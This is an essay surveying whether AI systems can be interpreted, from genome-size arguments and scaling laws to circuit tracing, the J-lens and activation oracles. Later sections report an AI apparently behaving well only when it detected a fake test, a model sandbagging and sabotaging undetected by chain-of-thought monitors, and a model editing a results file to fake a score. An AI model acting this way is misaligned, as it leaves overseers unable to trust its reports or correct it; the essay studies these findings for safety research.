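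People can understand something in principle without understanding it in detail. No two logs burn alike, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that we may never be able to say which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float off to the west. But people did learn what fire is, why it happens and how to make it. Intelligence could likewise have general principles that humans can learn, even if particular minds are very messy. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear that a short, complete description of a large language model exists, since the machinery behind one habit might be spread over a thousand places in the network.

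They also think there must be a level of explanation between neurons and everyday talk about reasons. Some people with amnesia tell a nurse the same joke again and again, word for word, so something in the brain must be doing much the same calculation each time, despite small differences from one morning to the next. They also argue that there is structure to learn because your mother can predict you better than any formal model of the brain can. That last argument is weaker than it seems, because your mother may predict you by imagining herself in your place, which uses her own brain as a rough working copy of yours. As with the Sinclair calculator, someone can get the right answers from a copy without having a theory of how it works.

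They cite two examples of progress: Solomonoff's method, which defines exactly what it means for a hypothesis to be "simple" and to "fit" the evidence, and Deep Blue, a chess program whose hand-written code people fully understand. The shorter page *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* answers its title question with "Probably", and adds that people have so far worked out only tiny parts of trained networks. The historical argument is suggestive, but it draws on sciences that succeeded. The argument from repetition is better because it relies on a fact about brains. It shows that some pattern lies behind human versatility, but not how many parts the pattern has.

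Yudkowsky thought in 2002 that intelligence had many principles, and called it "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He accused AI researchers of physics envy, the hope that one discovery would explain the whole subject. He said they had tried logic, then parallel processing, then other single ideas, and discarded each one. He compared the mind's parts to organs such as the heart, which isn't a tool for hunting, though a person can't hunt or do anything else without it. He thought knowing that neurons produce intelligence helps someone build a mind about as much as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms helps them build a bicycle.

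This is compatible with the view that people can learn the principles. Medical students learn anatomy even though it has no single equation. A theory of intelligence with 500 principles would disappoint McCarthy, but a person could study it for years and a team could divide it up. People couldn't learn an endless list of principles, and Richard Sutton thinks minds contain something closer to that.

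### Special tools and the bitter lesson

Cosmides and Tooby base their argument on how minds evolved. Physicists have good reason to prefer simple theories, but an animal is more like a machine to be reverse-engineered, with many different parts that make sense only through what they do together. Evolution keeps whatever works, whether or not the design is simple or general. Some animal abilities, such as the instincts by which birds navigate, fit this account very well. In people, the division between specialised and general abilities is less clear. Yudkowsky mentions a brain area that seems specialised for recognising faces, and evidence from patients with brain damage that it may have a more general function, supporting any very fine visual expertise a person acquires.

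Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, says that building special tools into machines has gone badly. Over 70 years of AI research, people kept building what they knew into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and simpler methods that used far more computing overtook them. Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that used massive search, and the same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods did better than programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that searched for edges and simple shapes, but have since abandoned all of those methods.

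Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, because these are part of an endlessly complex outside world.

Sutton's history supports the advice about what to build in, but it doesn't show that people can't understand what a network has learned. Nobody built dials for numbers into GPT-J, and Sutton would probably have expected them to do harm if someone had. Kantamneni and Tegmark still found something close to dials there after training, and most people can follow how they work. A mind may therefore learn simple structure even if building that structure in would have been a mistake. Arithmetic is unusually orderly, though, so how much of a mind has such simple structure is an open question.

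Sutton is also less sceptical about principles than that phrase suggests. He wants researchers to build in "meta-methods", which are short, general principles for finding and storing the world's complexity, and he names search and learning as the two that keep improving with more computing. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about animals, describing a brain as a mass of neurons arranged cleverly enough to learn whatever it needs, with abilities that improve together as it gets bigger. But Sutton doesn't think today's AI has all the principles it needs. According to the summary of his views in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, he regards large language models as a dead end because they can't learn on the job the way people and other animals do.

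Lillicrap and Kording draw the same distinction by comparing two games. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but anyone can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go. People have learned to play it better from centuries of manuals, but these don't come close to a complete account of good play. There are always more rules after the first few, and together the later ones matter a lot. Seeing is probably like Go. Researchers have had trouble shrinking networks that recognise photographs below about 100,000 numbers, and even the shrunken networks make no sense to people. Human knowledge is much larger. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and one estimate puts what they learn about their own language at 1.5 megabytes.

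Lillicrap and Kording think this knowledge comes from the world and mostly can't be compressed, while the rules by which a brain develops and learns may well be short. They suggest that neuroscientists focus less on how the brain works and more on how it learns to work. Neuroscientists who succeeded at this would know how an infant becomes a chess player or a nurse, but they wouldn't be able to predict what a particular person was about to do.

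### What fits in a genome

The size of the human genome is a reason to expect the rules to be short. It has about 3 billion letters, and because there are four kinds of letter, each one takes 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

A brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To say where one synapse leads, a list has to pick out one neuron in 100 billion, which takes 37 bits. The whole list would take

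10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes,

without recording how strong any connection is. That is about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Even a single bit for each synapse would come to more than 16,000 genomes. So the genome can't contain a wiring list. It has to contain something more like rules for growing a brain and letting it learn.

The 750 megabytes also have to specify the rest of the body, and much of the genome is repetitive or doesn't code for proteins. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the genome acts through only about 20,000 genes, most of which don't store information for the brain, though nobody knows how much the non-coding parts contribute.

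One objection is that a genome is like a recipe, which can be short because cooks already know how to make a white sauce. DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, and the length of a description always depends on the machine that reads it. In complexity theory, the shortest descriptions for two machines can differ in length only by a fixed amount, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, but nobody knows how long that program would be for a cell. Thompson's circuit shows that this dependence matters in practice, since the same 1,800 bits worked less well on another part of the chip.

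This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Liver cells and yeast cells read DNA with much the same machinery as neurons, so little of that machinery can be specific to thinking. A fertilised egg also has no list of the brain's wiring stored elsewhere.

What a brain learns also depends on experience. A child who never hears or sees a language, for example, won't learn one. The genome's 750 megabytes therefore don't limit how much an adult brain has learned. Lillicrap and Kording use the genome to argue that the learning rules are compact, not what the brain learns with them, so their argument doesn't bear on whether anyone could understand a particular adult in detail.

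A more serious problem with the genome argument is that 750 megabytes is a lot of information, enough to fill 1,500 novels of half a million letters each. It could hold 7,500 of Cosmides and Tooby's special tools if each took 100 kilobytes, so the argument doesn't rule out a mind made of such tools. Even a short recipe may be baffling, as Thompson's was.

### A theory of deep learning

If the simplicity is in the rules of learning, AI researchers are well placed to find it. They wrote the rules for their own networks, and they can record every weight at every step of training. Simon and colleagues think a real theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the branches of physics that study motion. They admit it has a long way to go. Engineers still make little use of theory in their daily work and train networks with methods they found mostly by trial and error.

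Its best-known regularities are scaling laws. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and one might expect it to depend on hundreds of design choices in some hopelessly tangled way. Within a family of models, it actually follows a simple curve set by the amount of computing, the amount of data and the size of the network. For computing power C, the curve has the form

loss = (constant / C)^α.

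With α = 0.05, close to the figure that OpenAI researchers measured for language models in 2020, ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing. Engineers use such curves to plan large models before training them.

Nobody knows for certain why the curves have this shape or what fixes α. Most of the many candidate explanations trace it to patterns in the data, but no theory can yet reliably predict α from a realistic dataset and a network design. Our understanding of scaling laws is like that of planetary motion after Kepler had described the shape of the orbits but before Newton had explained it.

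Other results come with more of an explanation. Suppose gradient descent with learning rate η trains a single weight w whose error is ½sw², where s is the sharpness, or how steeply the error curves upwards. The slope is sw, so each step turns w into

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w.

If η = 0.01 and s = 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w changes sign each time but shrinks towards 0. If s = 250, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so it swings further from 0 each time. The boundary is s = 2/η, here 200. When researchers train real networks in the simplest way, using all the data at every step, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays near it. Theorists can now explain why it stays there, which is that the growing swings push the network towards flatter regions. By 2025 they could closely predict the course of training in some realistic networks, but they still couldn't explain why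 the sharpness climbs in such networks.

Theory also has some practical uses. The best learning rate usually changes as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error on a huge model takes a lot of computation. A mathematical study of infinitely wide networks showed how to set up a model so that the best rate hardly changes with width, which lets engineers find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

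Simon and colleagues also report signs of the kind of repetition that Yudkowsky and Soares look for. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If that holds up, understanding one network would help people understand the next. But work published in 2026 found that the convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and nobody has settled which measure is right.

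Almost all of these results are about averages. Researchers can use a scaling law to estimate how well a planned model will predict text overall, but not to tell whether it will learn that balloons are made of rubber or why it will get a particular sum wrong. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They don't want a theory that describes everything, and they say a mechanics of learning is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They leave those questions to interpretability, which they compare to biology, while comparing their own subject to physics.

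Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described this way, since each neuron may be different and may carry the effects of events from decades ago. Their objection doesn't undermine a theory of how networks learn, which has already made correct predictions, but it is a reason to doubt that such a theory could describe what a network has learned. Simon and colleagues think that would also require a theory of the data, which would explain which patterns in text and images networks pick up. They list this as an open problem and expect a solution within ten years. Sutton's remark about the endless complexity of the outside world suggests that the full account would never be finished, though a few broad patterns might still explain most of what a network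 learns first.

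## Whether more capable AI systems are harder to interpret

If networks learn a few broad patterns first and then endless details, each more capable AI system should contain more to explain. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) concluded that people will soon be unable to keep up. He thinks interpretability is neither achievable nor needed.

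### Schwartz and Golubeva

Schwartz starts by comparing the sizes of brains and language models. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, while PaLM, then one of Google's language models, had 540 billion weights. By his crude estimate, such models were growing tenfold every year, whereas our ancestors' brains took 10 million years to triple in size. The brain has about 185 times as many synapses as PaLM had weights, a gap that tenfold yearly growth would close in a little over two years. He expected models to surpass us by the end of the decade.

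Schwartz's better argument comes from particle physics. Top quarks are unstable, so physicists recognise them from the particles they decay into. Physicists traditionally look for signs that theory predicts, such as evidence of a particle called the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data, with no physics built in, does significantly better. Researchers can extract a handful of familiar measurements from the network, but it always outperforms those measurements used alone. He thinks the part that these measurements don't explain is the key to the network's power and will grow as networks improve.

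He also says that physicists value symmetry and good notation because people have to break a subject into manageable blocks. A machine may not need either, and it may use more powerful concepts that no human could grasp. We don't expect to teach calculus to a cat, and he sees no more reason to expect machines to explain things to us. He looks forward to AI research that goes beyond his own understanding, just as people admire athletes who do what they can't.

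In *On interpretability in AI* (2022), the AI researcher Anna Golubeva disagrees with nearly all of this. She doubts that a weight is equivalent to a synapse, and notes that a network's success depends on its training data as well as its size. Her main example is a network that classified medical x-rays. It worked well on images from the laboratory that had supplied its training data and badly on images from another. Researchers found that it was relying largely on the laboratory's markings in the margins. After they corrected this, its performance still varied with the imaging device and the patient's age and ethnicity.

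The x-ray case is a strong argument against the claim that nobody needs interpretability, because a network can pass every test its makers thought of by relying on something that doesn't work elsewhere. An ordinary test on another laboratory's images revealed that something was wrong, but the researchers had to examine what the network was using before they knew what to fix.

Golubeva is less convincing about what is achievable. She says we should expect machines to be able to explain things to us because we build them and can engineer them to our needs. But engineers build the training procedure and don't choose the weights, so building a network doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain it. Schwartz's remainder doesn't settle what is achievable either, because a longer or less familiar explanation might account for the network behavior that a few familiar measurements can't.

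### Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It could examine about 200 million positions a second and scored them using roughly 8,000 features that its builders had put in, such as the safety of the king. None of the builders could play nearly as well as Deep Blue, and they couldn't have worked out its next move without running it. But they knew what each part was for. Near the end of the first game, it made a pointless rook move. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, later explained that a bug had made it choose a move at random, and that the team had fixed the bug.

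A system can be far more capable than its makers at a task and still be understandable to them. AlphaZero, a program from 2017, plays chess better than Deep Blue did, but it learned by playing against itself. Its makers understand the search procedure they wrote, but a trained network evaluates the positions, and nobody labelled the network's weights. Comparing the two programs suggests that training, rather than superhuman play, makes a system opaque.

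Someone who agrees with Schwartz can reply that Deep Blue could only play chess. Nobody has written a program by hand that can summarise a contract, translate a poem and repair software. If broad capability comes only from training, the most capable systems will be opaque in practice, even though capability isn't the cause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that for decades the conventional wisdom was that people couldn't understand trained networks.

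### A network that adds on a dial

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small trained network does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 + 50 comes to 37 (150 minus 113). The network had just over 200,000 weights. It trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to do the others by grokking.

It finds 100 + 50 as follows:

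1. It places each number on a dial. On one dial, adding 1 turns the pointer by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. Leaving out complete turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. The network stores each direction as a cosine and a sine.
2. It adds the angles by multiplying these numbers, using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) ≈ −0.864, the cosine of 210.3°. A similar rule gives the sine.
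3. It scores each of the 113 possible answers by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The number 37 is also at 210.3°, so the angle is 0° and the score is 1.
4. It does the same on four other dials, which turn by 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and adds up the scores.

The network needs several dials because one can't separate the answers clearly. On the first dial, 45 is 3.2° from 37 and scores 0.998, while 37 scores 1. But if the scores from all five dials are added with equal weight, 37 gets 5 and 45 gets about 1.4. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because the dials wrap round. Nanda's team checked the explanation by removing parts of the network's activity. Removing any of the five dials made its answers worse, and removing everything else from its output did no harm.

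Kantamneni and Tegmark later found similar dials in GPT-J, but in the small network researchers could follow the method from input to answer. Even so, one explanation may not fit every network that does the same sums. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that researchers call this method the Clock, and that another team has proposed a different method, the Pizza, for some designs. A Pizza network averages the two positions on the dial instead of multiplying. The point halfway between 140.2° and 70.1° lies in the direction 105.1°, half of 210.3°, so the network can still find the answer.

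Training can therefore produce a network that humans can understand. But this network performs only one task, and a large language model has hundreds of thousands of times as many weights.

### Olah's curve

According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Olah, one of the first researchers to try to reverse-engineer trained networks systematically, thinks that as models get stronger they become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Hubinger warns that this is his own interpretation of what Olah believes.

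The simplest models are easy to interpret. If a model predicts that a house will sell for 40,000 plus 2,500 for each square metre, anyone can see what it has learned. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret. Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations.

Even stronger models have enough capacity to represent the proper concepts, and they become easier to interpret. Olah compares two networks that recognise objects in photographs. He finds InceptionV1, from 2014, more interpretable than AlexNet, from 2012. InceptionV1 is also much more accurate, although it is smaller, with only about a twelfth as many weights.

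Olah expects this improvement to continue until models reach roughly human level. After that, he thinks, their concepts will still be crisp but increasingly alien to us. Hubinger suspects that this later drop in interpretability would happen only if humans interpreted the models unaided, and that AI assistance might prevent it.

The curve is a conjecture, and its last part is hard to test because AI systems don't reach human level at everything at once. The meaning of "alien" is also unclear. Parity is alien to someone who has only twisted a Rubik's Cube at random, but people can learn it. They might also be able to learn a crisp concept that nobody has thought of yet. Schwartz's argument requires the stronger claim that humans could never form some of these concepts.

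### Tests on vision models

Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested in 2023 whether newer vision models are easier to interpret. Participants saw some images that strongly activated one unit of a network and others that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. People who can do this reliably have some idea of what the unit responds to. Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, none of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some appeared to be harder. Increasing the size of the model or its training set didn't make it easier to interpret.

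Brendel and Zimmermann, with David Klindt, then developed an automatic measure that predicts how well people will do at this task. In 2024 they applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

This is evidence against the rising part of Olah's curve, but it only concerns single units. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept across many units. Each unit then helps represent several unrelated concepts and looks confusing by itself. A more capable network could therefore have clearer concepts but units that are harder to interpret. To test this, researchers first have to separate the concepts.

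### Tracing one answer at a time

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tried to do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model that adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. They trained a replacement model to imitate it using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a kind of rhyme. For a given prompt, their software draws a graph showing which features affected which others on the way to the answer. The graph also has nodes for the replacement model's errors, and nobody can interpret those nodes.

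For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to favour Austin. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also worked alongside the two-step one.

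Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying, though still very partial, insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, a trained person can sometimes spot the main steps in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. If each word a model wrote took an hour to explain, a 10,000-word chain of reasoning would take about five years of full-time work.

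The main obstacle here was the number of parts involved and the way training had mixed them together, not the model's capability. Many schoolchildren could answer the question about Dallas, so the idea wasn't too advanced for the researchers. Yet their most consistent finding was "massive complexity" behind the answers to even simple questions.

Greater capability seems to have made models easier to interpret in one respect. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku represent the same idea in any language, and such features were less common in a smaller, less capable model. That fits the rising part of Olah's curve, because one general concept is easier to study than a separate version for each language. But the comparison involved only two models, which differed in size as well as capability.

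An experiment OpenAI published in 2025 separated the effects of training and capability more clearly. Its researchers trained small networks on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each unit was connected to only a few others. The circuits that performed simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Two equally capable systems can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to interpret. However, the sparse networks need far more computing to reach the same performance, and the ones OpenAI studied were much less capable than its commercial models.

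### Words the model doesn't say

Gurnee and colleagues published a method in July 2026 that takes much less work. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger and more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

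A language model processes text in a series of layers. Let h be the activity at one layer. A small change in h affects the activity at the final layer, both for the current word and for later ones. The researchers measured these effects across a thousand texts and averaged them to get a table of numbers, J. The model already has its own table, W, which turns activity at the final layer into a score for each possible word. To read an earlier layer, they calculate

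scores = W × norm(J × h),

where norm rescales the numbers. The highest-scoring words show what the activity would tend to make the model say. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out a general tendency to express an idea and ignores how one particular passage happens to use it. A table like J is called a Jacobian, so the researchers named their method the J-lens.

In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered 8, and the J-lens showed "spider" partway through the layers, although that word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the model was using the pattern to get its answer.

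These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed the strongest of them, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to. The J-lens evidently shows some of the information the model uses to reason, but misses much of what the model does routinely.

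The lens can also reveal things that the model's answers don't. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation wasn't real.

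Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but people can read part of its reasoning with the J-lens, which takes one matrix multiplication per layer. So how easily people can interpret a model depends on their tools as well as on the model. However, the J-lens and the method used on Haiku reveal different things. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes finding the variables a model uses from finding the algorithm that computes them. He says the J-lens does only the first. For example, when a model works out 3² − 2, the lens shows "nine" and then "seven", but not how the model squared 3.

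Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a freely downloadable model with 27 billion weights, so the findings aren't unique to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the patterns change with a model's size. They suggest testing whether smaller models have fewer patterns, less reliable ones or none.

The J-lens is also poorly suited to finding concepts that people lack. It can only identify ideas that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and it doesn't show how ideas relate to one another. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has the legs. At some points the highest-scoring words make no sense to the researchers, as might happen if the model had begun to use concepts that people lack. The researchers don't know whether these words are noise, a concept with no one-word name, or something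 meaningful that they are failing to recognise.

### Astra's written reasoning

People can also follow some models by reading what they write. A reasoning model writes a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer, and companies check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), the policy analyst Peter Wildeford says reading such steps was one of the few ways to work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

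OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, the most capable it has broadly released, and reports that Astra has lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a more detailed OpenAI document that calls the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

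OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to hide what it was doing. It found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that don't need much reasoning. It also says Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

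Part of the explanation may be Astra's design. Kahn reports that part of the model is a "looped Transformer". An ordinary language model passes its activity through each layer once for each word, and has to use the text it writes to carry out longer calculations. A looped model sends activity through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more of the work without showing it in the text. Looping saves computing, as do other new designs that would leave less of the reasoning in the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He also expects monitoring to become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

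Astra differs from Sol in capability, design and training, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference contributed. But greater control over written reasoning is itself a capability, and it makes a model harder to monitor. This is the clearest case so far of a system becoming harder to interpret partly because it is more capable.

However, this differs from the difficulty that Schwartz predicted. Astra's monitors missed the sabotage because the evidence wasn't written down, not because the ideas were too advanced for them, just as a teacher can't mark working that a student has done in her head. Olah's plan for auditing models also has trouble with this, since Hubinger says it works best when a system isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Researchers can still measure a looped model's internal activity, and OpenAI says its results show that it's important to develop methods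 that look beyond the chain of thought.

### What interpretability teams say they can do

In 2019 Olah thought researchers might eventually turn a whole network back into code that people could read. It might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. The leading teams claim much less for their current methods.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic say the J-lens is practical to run on large numbers of conversations, flagging some for people to review. They describe a case from checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, in which someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score and it edited the file of results instead. While the model was entering the false figures, the lens showed the word "manipulation". But the researchers don't claim that watching for such words is enough to catch every dangerous plan. A harmful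 habit might become so routine that it no longer involves the patterns the lens detects, just as continuing a Spanish passage doesn't.

In Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda predicts that the J-lens will be moderately useful for auditing Google's Gemini models, mainly by suggesting possibilities the auditors hadn't considered. He expects many false alarms and wouldn't be surprised if the lens were no help in a particular investigation. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and says basically no existing interpretability technique can do that reliably.

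In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues similarly thought there was a very significant chance that their graphs would miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing wrong with a model would be only slight evidence that it was safe.

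## Whether the interpreter must be more capable than the subject

When interpretability teams have trouble explaining an AI system, the cause could be the system or the limits of the people studying it. One way to find out is to have a different interpreter study the same system.

### GPT-4 as an interpreter of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain all 307,200 neurons in the much weaker GPT-2. The Decoder described their method in three steps:

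1. GPT-4 saw some texts, with numbers showing how active a neuron was at each word, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 used only that explanation to guess how active the neuron would be at each word of a text.
3. The researchers scored the explanation by how closely the guesses followed the real activity.

For example, a neuron's activity on the four words "We left Toronto yesterday" might be 0, 0, 8 and 2. Someone who knew only that the neuron responds to Canadian cities might guess 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the two lists is 0.97, so the explanation gets a high score even though it doesn't account for the activity on "yesterday".

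More capable interpreters got higher scores on average. But GPT-4 did worse than people, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of 1 per cent, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. The method also worked less well on larger subjects.

GPT-4 often explained GPT-2's neurons poorly despite being far more capable, so a large advantage in capability isn't enough to make a good interpreter. Part of the problem was that the researchers asked for a short description of each neuron, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no accurate short description, however capable the interpreter is.

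A high score didn't guarantee that an explanation was right. Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations by checking whether a neuron responded to every text about the supposed concept and to no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

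### Models that explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared interpreters more directly. Their main subject was Llama-3.1-8B, a freely downloadable model with 8 billion weights. They trained a copy of it and four other models to explain the original.

The first task was to describe features, the kind of pattern Lindsey and colleagues used in their graphs. The researchers inserted each feature into the interpreter as if it were a word and asked the interpreter what the word meant. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". Two of the interpreters needed a table of numbers to translate the subject's activity into their own format. For the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers tried both a random starting table and one they had already trained to match the two models' activity.

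The table below shows how well each interpreter's descriptions agreed with reference descriptions of features it hadn't seen, and how well its descriptions of whole activity patterns predicted where those patterns occur in ordinary text. A perfect score is 100 in both columns.

| Interpreter of Llama-3.1-8B | Agreement with reference descriptions | Prediction of activity |
|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
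| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Its own chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random table at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, table trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Itself, with no training in explanation | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many weights as the subject and is more capable, but it was a worse interpreter. A better translation table removed most of its disadvantage on the reference descriptions. On a second score for the same features, it tied with the subject's copy, at 45.2 to 45.1. It therefore seems to have mainly had trouble reading the activity. It still did much worse on whole activity patterns, possibly because the translation lost some information.

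Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that a model has "privileged access" to itself, meaning it can use information about its own workings that other models can't. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did about as well as the subject's copy. Its activity is very similar to the subject's, and the researchers found that this similarity generally predicted how good an interpreter would be. When the subject was Gemma-2-9B, its chat version scored 57 per cent on the reference descriptions and its own copy scored 43. An interpreter seems to benefit from resembling the subject, but it doesn't have to be a copy of it.

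Two further tasks tested whether models could predict the results of experiments on themselves. In one, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The interpreter had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 9 per cent for Qwen without the training. In the other task, predicting the effect of activation patching, Qwen's copy was right 64 per cent of the time and Llama 54 per cent.

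These results don't show that Qwen's copy could detect how Qwen reached its answers, because it may simply have predicted how a model like itself would answer. In the patching task, the copy still got 60 per cent right when the researchers trained it without giving it the activity they were going to insert. These two tasks also compared models of similar size, so they don't show how a much more capable interpreter would do.

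The reference descriptions were imperfect because another automated method had written them. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not". The reference described it as a feature for technical computing terms, while the trained interpreter correctly described it as marking contrasts. When the researchers examined 100 answers that had scored zero, they attributed about 27 to the interpreter's errors and more than 40 to poor reference descriptions. An interpreter can evidently learn to write better descriptions than the ones it learned from, but a score based on those descriptions won't show the improvement.

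### Reading another model's activity

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about another model's activity. One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The interpreter, or oracle, began as the ordinary Gemma-2-9B. Its training included answering questions about a model's instructions, judging whether a review was positive, and predicting the words before or after a piece of text, but it did not include activity from any model with a secret.

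The researchers showed the oracle the subjects' activity from conversations that didn't reveal the secret word, then asked it for the word. It was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In a test on models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracle was retrained from the same model as the subjects and had no obvious advantage over them in general capability. An interpreter about as capable as its subject can therefore sometimes discover what the subject has learned to hide.

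Someone who didn't already know the secret word would still be unwise to believe an oracle that is wrong four times out of five. An oracle may also reconstruct the text around the activity and answer from that, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. A person could get the same answer by reading the text, so the answer would reveal nothing about the model's hidden reasoning.

### Introspection

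If a model can report on its own workings without special training, people might not need a separate interpreter. In a 2025 experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from examples. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the examples didn't contain.

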